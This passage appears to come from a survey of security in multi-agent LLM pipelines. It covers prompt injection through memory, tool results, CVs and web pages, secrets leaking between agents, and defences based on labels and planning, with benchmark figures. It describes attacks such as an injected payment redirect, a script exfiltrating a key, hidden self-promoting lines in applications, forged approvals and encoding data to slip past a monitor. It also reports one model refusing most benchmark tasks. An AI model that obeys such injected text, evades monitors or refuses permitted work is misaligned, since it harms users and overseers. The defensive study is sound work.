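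When another helper's answer contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful answer in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 systems. This happened in only 760 of the 27,826 valid runs, so 72.0% is not an overall failure rate. A second opinion may therefore not correct misplaced trust. Of three defences Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the helpers' identities worked most consistently. A name or signature can help trace a message, but the label on its content should depend on where the content came from.

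### Memory as a delayed message

Agents can also pass untrusted data through a shared file, a database or their own notes, where another agent, or the same agent later, may read it. If the text is stored without the label marking it as untrusted, the reader may mistake an attacker's words for an agent's own conclusions.

Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks her agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday, she asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the planner reads the stored invoice, the instruction may change its plan. Even if the plan is correct, the payment may go to the attacker's account.

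Their system, SPA, stores each result with a label and a description. The planner writes the description when it plans the step, before any tool runs, so the attacker can't influence the wording. On Tuesday, the planner sees the description but not the invoice. If the plan needs the invoice, the program retrieves it with Monday's label still attached. As in FIDES, a quarantined model's summary of the invoice keeps the label.

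SPA checks the whole plan before running any of it. On Tuesday, the plan would pass an untrusted account number to the payment tool. If that tool accepts only trusted data, SPA rejects the plan and the agent makes no payment, even if the invoice is genuine. The planner doesn't get a second attempt, because feedback from a failed plan could give an attacker another way to influence the planner.

Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo with tasks that span several requests. With label checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The agent still retrieved earlier results from memory 89.9% of the time when they were available and needed, compared with 95.4% without checks. Most of the lost tasks failed because they required the agent to act on outside data.

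*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) protects memory without changing the agent. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and a monitor outside it intercepts files and network requests that cross the boundary. The monitor can't trace which inputs ended up in a particular file, so it gives every location the agent writes to the combined labels of everything the agent had read before. If a coding agent reads an outsider's guide and then writes notes, the notes are untrusted in later sessions too, even if they contain nothing from the guide.

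Labels this broad would block a lot of legitimate work, so Kairos can postpone a decision. In one example, an outsider's guide leads a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a new version of the code. Kairos holds the script in a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. Kairos blocks the request, and a reviewer (a person or another language model) rejects the script based on this evidence.

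On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, about the same as without Kairos. A strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve completed only 42.7%. However, Girrens and Wang point out that AgentDojo resets the agent's state between tasks, so these results don't test whether labels survive in memory.

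The monitor detects secrets by comparing text, ignoring only differences in capitalisation and spacing, so an agent that encoded a password before sending it would get past the monitor. Hempel and colleagues assume that agents don't deliberately disguise data, even when following an attacker's instructions.

### When a secret loses its list of readers

Suppose the user's email assistant is split into two agents, one that reads the user's mail and one that writes to the user's manager. The mail agent is allowed to read the colleague's email about her medical treatment. It tells the writing agent why she will be late but leaves out her request for privacy, and the writing agent includes the reason in its message to the manager. No attacker is involved, and the writing agent could not tell that the reason was private.

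Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measured how often secrets spread between agents in this way. They took 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law, each with a private detail and rules about who could have it. They then ran each scenario with different numbers and arrangements of agents, and counted how often the detail reached an agent that wasn't in the original scenario. With no attacker, the results were:

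| Arrangement | Scenarios where the secret reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Two original agents | 0% |
| Seven agents, one coordinating the rest | 35.3% |
| Seven agents, all able to message each other | 44.1% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy of three levels | 49.9% |

The first arrangement's figure is zero by definition because it has no added agents. Comparing the three groups of seven is more informative, since they differ only in how the agents are connected. The highest figure in the paper, 52.2%, comes from tests with an attacker inside the hierarchy, so the attacker made little difference.

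Ogundoyin and Ikram gave the added agents no permission to see the private details, but some of these disclosures might be acceptable in a real company if an added agent needed the information for its work. The paper's overall measures also conflict. It reports that secrets reached an unauthorised recipient in at least 84% of scenarios, but that an unauthorised disclosure of any kind occurred in only 61% to 63%. By its own definitions, the first figure can't be larger than the second.

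The most common trigger was a request to confirm something. Agents revealed the secret in 25.9% of the turns that contained such a request, and in less than 3% of any other kind of turn, probably because the easiest way to confirm a detail is to repeat it.

*AgentLeak* (2026), the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, describes current software for building agents as filtering what enters and leaves the whole system, but not what the agents send each other. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, its tests found that checking only the final output would miss 41.7% of violations. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, adds that when the agents belong to different organisations, each organisation sees only its own side of the exchange. The sender therefore can't check what happens to the secret after sending it.

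Removing every sensitive detail from the messages is a poor solution, because some agents need those details. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared blanket removal with a filter that first checks whether the recipient may have the detail. Unauthorised disclosures fell from 96.7% without a filter to 28.3% with blanket removal and 29.25% with the recipient check. But the recipient check preserved 94.1% of the authorised disclosures, while blanket removal preserved only 20.5%. Nearly all the leaks that got past the recipient check happened because the filter failed to recognise the secret.

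Even if every message is harmless alone, several together may reveal a secret. One agent might tell the manager that the colleague is away every Tuesday morning, while another sends him the bill for her taxis to a hospital. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that limiting what each agent reveals therefore doesn't limit what the whole pipeline reveals. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked 172,949 pairs of agents for any that could together work out a secret neither had alone, and found none.

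## How should a pipeline divide reading, secrets and authority?

A pipeline's designer can prevent many of these failures before anything runs by deciding what each agent may read, which secrets it may hold and what it may do. To protect integrity, an agent that reads untrusted data should not decide on consequential actions. To protect confidentiality, an agent that holds secrets should not be able to pass data on unless something checks who will receive it. A pipeline can follow either rule and still break the other.

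### Where the rules come from

A designer can derive both rules by working out labels in advance. She lists everything an agent might read and joins the labels to find the most restrictive label its context could have. Suppose a company's hiring agent may read applicants' CVs and the company's pay records. In the worst case, its context is untrusted, because applicants wrote the CVs, and may be read only by the few people allowed to see both sources. The trusted-action rule would then block every consequential action the agent requested, so the designer might as well give those actions to an agent that never reads a CV. The permitted-reader rule would let the hiring agent send data only to people allowed to see both sources, so every route out of the agent needs that check.

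The integrity rule limits who makes a decision, not what the resulting message may contain. A messaging agent may send the hiring manager a summary of untrusted CVs if the user has already decided that the message should go to her. An agent may also both read untrusted data and hold secrets, provided it can't take consequential actions and everything it passes on is checked.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes a similar division for scientific work. One part of the system reads documents, web pages and emails and proposes actions, but can't run privileged tools. Another part runs those tools but receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields. Ordinary code checks each proposed action against a policy.

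This position paper has no experiments. Its division is looser than the integrity rule because the part that reads the documents still chooses which action to propose. The code would stop an injected document from triggering a forbidden action, but not from triggering a permitted action that the user didn't want. Bhattarai and Vu claim only to prevent forbidden actions and forbidden flows of information.

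Their example labels form a single scale, from untrusted through internal to confidential. A CV doesn't fit on this scale because it is both untrusted and confidential. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on coding agents, uses separate scales for source and sensitivity. It combines them into five levels for checking a single tool call, with everything sensitive at the top level, but keeps both values for files and for data that agents share.

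*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) also gives databases separate labels for integrity and privacy, and labels each agent by whether it came from a verified source. The agent label helps when a company downloads agents from a public hub. But an agent from a verified source can still read a hostile CV, so the agent also needs a label for what it has read.

### Following one rule and breaking the other

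Suppose a company has an agent that reviews applicants' public portfolio sites and rejects the weak ones. The agent holds no secrets, so it satisfies the confidentiality rule however many ways it has to send data out. But it breaks the integrity rule, because it reads pages that applicants wrote and also decides who advances. An applicant can hide a line on their page that gets them accepted.

Suppose another agent reads only the recruiter's requests and the company's pay records, and can email anyone. No outsider can steer it, so it satisfies the integrity rule. But it breaks the confidentiality rule. When the recruiter asks it to write to an applicant about an offer, it might mention what the rest of the team earns, even with no attacker involved.

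Taking away the pay agent's email tool works only if the agent has no other way to pass data on. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* gives the example of an agent that reads a secret and writes it to disk, where another agent picks it up and sends it out. At the start, neither agent has both the secret and an outside connection, so checking each agent's tools separately would find nothing wrong. The proposed solution is a record of labels that covers the shared files as well as the agents.

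A shared conversation causes the same problem. The four-agent pipeline in *PRISM* (2026) appends each agent's output to a text that all the later agents receive. If the agent that searches for information repeats a password, the agents that write and run code receive it too. Third-party tools can also leak secrets, even if their developer has signed them. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a rule that requires each tool to declare in advance which outside destinations it may contact. An item may go to one of these destinations only if the destination is cleared for the item's label.

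The operating system can enforce part of the division. *Sandlock* (2026) runs each stage of a pipeline in its own sandbox, so the designer can deny network access to the stage that reads untrusted content and deny access to private files to the stage that uses the network. An attacker who takes over a stage gets only that stage's permissions. But Sandlock doesn't check the content that one stage passes to the next, so the attacker can still write text that later stages will read.

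### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a repair, multi-CaMeL, that protects the content of these handovers. In an ordinary pipeline, one agent calls another by sending a single piece of text. Multi-CaMeL splits the call into a message and a set of variables, and the receiving agent's planning model reads only the message.

In the job applicant case, where an instruction in the database reached the notification agent inside a summary, the handover would now look like this:

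- **Message:** send the provided summary to Julie on Slack.
- **Variables:** the summary.

The notification agent's planning model writes a program that fetches the variable and passes it to the Slack tool. The attacker's instruction may still reach Julie as part of the summary, but it can't add an email to the plan.

The system doesn't rely on the model to put things in the right channel. The interpreter that runs each agent's program enforces two properties:

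- **Instruction-channel integrity:** the message may not depend on the output of any tool.
- **Preserved provenance:** a value passed as a variable keeps the record of where it came from and who may read it.

Because of the restriction on messages, every agent plans from trusted text alone. In principle, someone could write the whole pipeline's plan in advance by inserting each child agent's plan at the point where its parent calls it. The restriction also covers data from trusted tools, so an orchestrator can't even put a department name from the company's own directory into a message.

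The preserved record lets a pipeline check confidentiality after a handover. The notification agent could refuse to send the summary to an outsider, because the record would show who was allowed to read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL without any such policy, so their results concern only integrity.

When a program skips a step, a message could depend on untrusted data without the current interpreter detecting it. The interpreter inherits this gap from CaMeL, where Garby and colleagues found it. The design also covers only agents arranged in a tree. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that share memory or send messages in both directions, but they suggest a general principle that information should never become more trusted by default when it passes from one agent to another.

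### Does multi-CaMeL stop more attacks?

Averaged over the five models, attacks on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

Almost all of the improvement comes from protecting the individual agents. Multi-CaMeL then lowers the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.0% by stopping the roughly nine attacks that had got past CaMeL on each agent, all against GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. CaMeL on each agent had already stopped every attack against the other three models, and GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack even without CaMeL.

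The nine attacks may not be independent, because the benchmark pairs each user task with several injections and a single badly written handover could account for several of the nine. If they were independent and both arrangements were equally safe, all nine would occur under the same arrangement only about once in 256 tests, which would be reasonably good evidence of a difference. For each of the two models separately, the 95% confidence intervals with and without the separate channels overlap.

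Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer ordinary tasks with both of these models, so some attacks may have failed because the pipeline stopped before it reached the vulnerable handover. This benchmark therefore provides only weak evidence that separate channels add protection.

A better reason to expect a benefit is that all nine attacks relied on boundary laundering, which the interpreter is built to prevent. Measuring the benefit fairly would require attacks written for these handovers.

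### What the separate channels cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how many tasks each pipeline completed when there was no attack. They used the 97 tasks adapted from AgentDojo and 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark on the maintenance of industrial equipment:

| Model | AgentDojo tasks: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
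|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Fable 5 scored low on the AgentDojo tasks partly because it refused 52 of the 97. It may have recognised them as part of a security test. Of the other 45, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

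The paper describes the further drop in task completion from adding the separate channels to CaMeL as modest. That is fair for AssetOpsBench, where the drop averages 3.2 percentage points, but on the AgentDojo tasks it averages about 8.7. On each agent, GPT-4.1 lost about a third of the tasks it had completed with CaMeL. The drop is smaller for the two strongest models, and in most cases CaMeL causes a larger drop than the separate channels do.

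Bhattarai and Vu suggest that a secure design should reduce task success by less than 10%. GPT-5.5 with multi-CaMeL met this target on AssetOpsBench but missed it on the AgentDojo tasks, where its success rate fell by almost a quarter. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, so current ones may do better.

Most failures occurred because the agents had to plan before they had any data and couldn't add a step later. In other cases, a child agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones. The parent's program continued as if the dates matched, so the user got a wrong answer even though nobody had attacked the pipeline.

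A task can also count as complete when the agent has done it badly. In one multi-CaMeL run that Peters-Gill and colleagues present as a success, a user asked for feedback to Dora and Eve based on their websites. The orchestrator's planning model wrote the feedback into its program before any agent had opened the sites, so neither the sites' content nor the attacker's instruction on Dora's page could influence it. Dora received praise for her clean design and informative content, though her page held little more than that instruction and her email address.

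### Letting the reading agent keep its tools

*Twin Agent* (2026) notes that the stricter designs prevent the agent with authority from using much of the information found during a task. Two other systems loosen the division so that the agent can use some of it.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) let an agent that reads untrusted data keep using any tool that accepts the agent's current label. Their agents act by writing short programs in Haskell, whose types can limit what a program does. The system rejects any program that uses an operation the developer hasn't allowed, and an established Haskell library tracks the labels while the program runs.

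When the main agent needs something from untrusted data, the system works as follows:

1. The main agent starts a sub-agent in a separate computation.
2. The sub-agent reads the data, and its own label becomes untrusted. The main agent's label stays the same.
3. The sub-agent can call further tools, but the library blocks any call that its new label doesn't permit.
4. The sub-agent returns a labelled result, which the main agent can pass to a tool without opening. If the main agent opens it, its own label changes too.

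A quarantined model can't call any tools. Zhou and colleagues instead tested a version of Biba's low-water mark policy, under which a sub-agent that had read Bob's Slack message could do only what Bob was already allowed to do. This relaxes the integrity rule, but Bob gains no new power by steering the sub-agent if the policy describes his privileges correctly.

They compared their system with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four models. With policies on and no attacks, their system completed 37 of the 84 runs and CaMeL completed 20. With policies off, their system completed 64 and CaMeL completed 61. The two systems enforced different policies, so the comparison with policies on doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting sub-agents use tools. Their system also took about three times as long as CaMeL, because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

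All the models resisted every AgentDojo attack, even with policies off. To test what would happen if an attack worked, Zhou and colleagues changed the program so that a sub-agent that received the attacker's text got no other instructions. They ran 735 of these forced attacks on each of the four models. Without policies, between 15.5% and 42.2% succeeded. With policies, the benchmark counted 29 of the 2,940 attacks as successful, but the researchers reviewed those runs and counted none as successful. In all 29, the agent had visited a fixed web address, which the policies allow because the address carries no data.

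The policies also stopped a lot of legitimate work. Under the forced attacks, the models completed 67% to 76% of their users' tasks without policies and 40% to 48% with them. Forcing the attacks is a more useful security test than running AgentDojo's attacks on models that ignore them, because it measures what the policies stop once an attacker controls the sub-agent.

### Reading in a temporary branch

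APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, returns a short answer that the main agent can read. It runs in an ordinary agent loop and creates a separate branch of the conversation only when the agent needs one.

Suppose a support agent has to read a public bug report and then update an internal database. If it read the report directly, its context would become untrusted and the program would block the update. Instead, it starts a branch to read the report and specifies the form of the answer, for example a ticket number, a severity level from a fixed list and a faulty component from another. When the branch answers, the program checks that the answer has the specified form, passes it to the main conversation and discards the rest of the branch.

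The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and the same label. The copy may include a secret that the main agent has already read, and a branch that started with a clean label could send that secret anywhere.

Like other limited answers, this one may be false or reveal something private. Checking its form therefore doesn't make it trusted or add anyone to its list of permitted readers, unless the designer decided in advance that it would. Discarding the branch also can't undo actions such as sending an email, so APPA records them in a log that all the branches share.

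Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 office scenarios that they wrote themselves. In one, an agent must send several employees their performance reviews without revealing anyone's review to a colleague. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 176 of 200 runs (88%) with branches and 56.5% without them. The branches made the agent more useful but no safer in these tests, since no attack succeeded in either case.

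Attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs against two versions of FIDES on the same scenarios. This is weak evidence about FIDES's design because, as the researchers acknowledge, their policies for it left out several rules that the scenarios tested, such as sending a message only once or only to an exact recipient. They also designed the scenarios to exercise APPA's features, so an independent test might be less favourable to APPA.

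### Why an approval is not permission

Many pipelines have one agent review an action before another carries it out. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when the reviewing agent fails. Their pipeline had four parts:

- **Supervisor:** ordinary code that passes each task along in a fixed order.
- **Researcher:** a model that retrieves documents and summarises them.
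- **Validator:** a model that approves or rejects the proposed action.
- **Executor:** the part that carries out approved actions on a database of emails.

The experiment used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, each run with three random seeds. In the main attack, the Validator was replaced with a routine that forged an approval every time. Without further checks, the Executor carried out every unsafe task. The defense added a signed token tied to the specific task and a separate permission check that compared the action and the data it would affect with a written policy. With both required before the Executor could act, it carried out none of the unsafe tasks.

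Safin and colleagues gave the attacker the signing key and tested each check alone to find out which one had worked. The token made no difference, because the attacker could sign forged approvals. The permission check alone stopped every unsafe action. A signature shows where a message came from, but not whether the policy permits the requested action. The token might still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the researchers didn't test this, and they ran the comparison with only one seed.

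The experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could take over a Validator, because the researchers built in a compromise that made it fail every time. The main tests were also easy for the permission check, because its policy used the same labels that decided which tasks counted as unsafe. A separate policy written by hand gave the same result, but the same group wrote it and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. The zeros therefore show that the program enforced its policy, but they don't show whether a company would write the right one.

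A second attack put a false approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. It caused no unsafe actions, even without the token and the permission check. The Validator treated the false approval as suspicious and rejected so much that it blocked 59% of safe tasks. With both checks on, it blocked 49%, but the checks can't have caused the difference, because they act only after the Validator has approved something.

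Safin and colleagues then added another model to remove false claims of approval before the Validator read the summary. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none. The permission check stopped all of these, so the Executor still did nothing unsafe. The false claims of approval were blatant, and a subtler document might have fooled both models.

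The permission check never reads the documents, so an attacker can't use their text to manipulate it. For the same reason, it can't assess whether a permitted action suits a particular case. If the policy allows job offers to applicants, the check will allow an offer to the wrong applicant.

### A layout for a hiring pipeline

The two rules, the separate channels and the permission check can be combined in one design. Suppose a recruiter asks a pipeline to summarise this month's applications for Julie, the hiring manager, together with the pay range for the job. Afterwards, the recruiter will choose whom to invite for interview. The layout below is a worked design, not a system that anyone has tested:

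| Agent | Reads | Label | Tools | May pass on | Integrity check | Confidentiality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The recruiter's request | Trusted, public | Calls to the other agents | Instructions, and variables it hasn't opened | Instructions can't depend on tool results | Variables keep their lists of readers |
| Application reader, one per applicant | One CV and cover letter | Untrusted, secret (applicant, recruiter and Julie) | None | Scores from 1 to 5 and a short summary, as variables | The program checks the form of the scores and keeps everything untrusted | The labelled variables are its only outlet |
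| Pay agent | The pay range for the job | Trusted, secret (recruiter and Julie) | Read-only search of pay records | The pay range, as a variable | Its instructions contain no applicant's text | The labelled variable is its only outlet |
| Messaging agent | Instructions from the orchestrator | Trusted, public | Slack and email | Messages | A permission check on the action and recipient, and the recruiter's approval for invitations | Every recipient must be a permitted reader of the contents |

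The application readers hold secrets and read untrusted data, but they have no tools. The messaging agent can act, but its planning model never reads an application. All the checks except the recruiter's approval run in ordinary code outside the models.

Let A and B be two applicants, R the recruiter and J Julie. A summary that draws on both applications may go only to people who can read both:

{A, R, J} ∩ {B, R, J} = {R, J}

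Julie may therefore receive the summary, but neither applicant may. The pay range has the same two permitted readers as the summary, so it can go in the same message.

Suppose applicant A hides an instruction in his CV to email every applicant's details to an outside address. The reader for his CV may try to follow the instruction, but that reader has no email tool and has never read the other applications. The instruction may end up in the summary, which reaches the messaging agent as a variable. The agent's plan has one call, a Slack message to Julie, so the worst result is a strange sentence in her summary. Even if a fault in the interpreter let the instruction into the plan, the program would block the email because the outside address isn't on the list of permitted readers.

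Suppose nobody attacks the pipeline, but the orchestrator mistakenly includes the pay range in an invitation to applicant B. The integrity checks pass because the plan and the pay range are both trusted. The confidentiality check blocks the message because B isn't allowed to read the pay range.

Invitations need the recruiter's approval because they depend on the scores, which are untrusted. Ordinary code can sort the applicants by score, but the recruiter decides whom to invite. Her approval endorses only the list of invitees. It also declassifies one fact, since an invited applicant learns that he did well compared with people whose applications he may not read. The program should show her each address along with the name, because the applicant supplied the address too.

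An applicant can still raise his own score by hiding a line in his application. A 5 obtained this way passes every check in the table, because 5 is a permitted answer. Giving each applicant a separate reader keeps his text from directly lowering other people's scores, but his 5 may still push someone else off the list. The recruiter can catch the manipulation only if she reads some of the applications herself.

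Secrets can also reach a permitted reader who doesn't need them. If B mentions an illness in her cover letter, the label allows it to appear in Julie's summary, because Julie is allowed to read the whole letter. The designer can reduce this risk by replacing the free-text summary with a fixed set of fields, such as years of experience and relevant qualifications. Fixed fields also leave less room for hidden instructions, but Julie would learn less about each applicant.

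Letting the application readers open applicants' portfolio sites would give them an outlet for private details, since the address in a web request can carry those details to whoever runs the site. The policies of Zhou and colleagues would block a web request from an agent that had already read sensitive data. It would be safer for the program to take the site's address from the application form and give it to another agent that reads nothing else. That agent's output would be untrusted but public, so the program could add it to the summary for Julie without changing who may read the summary.
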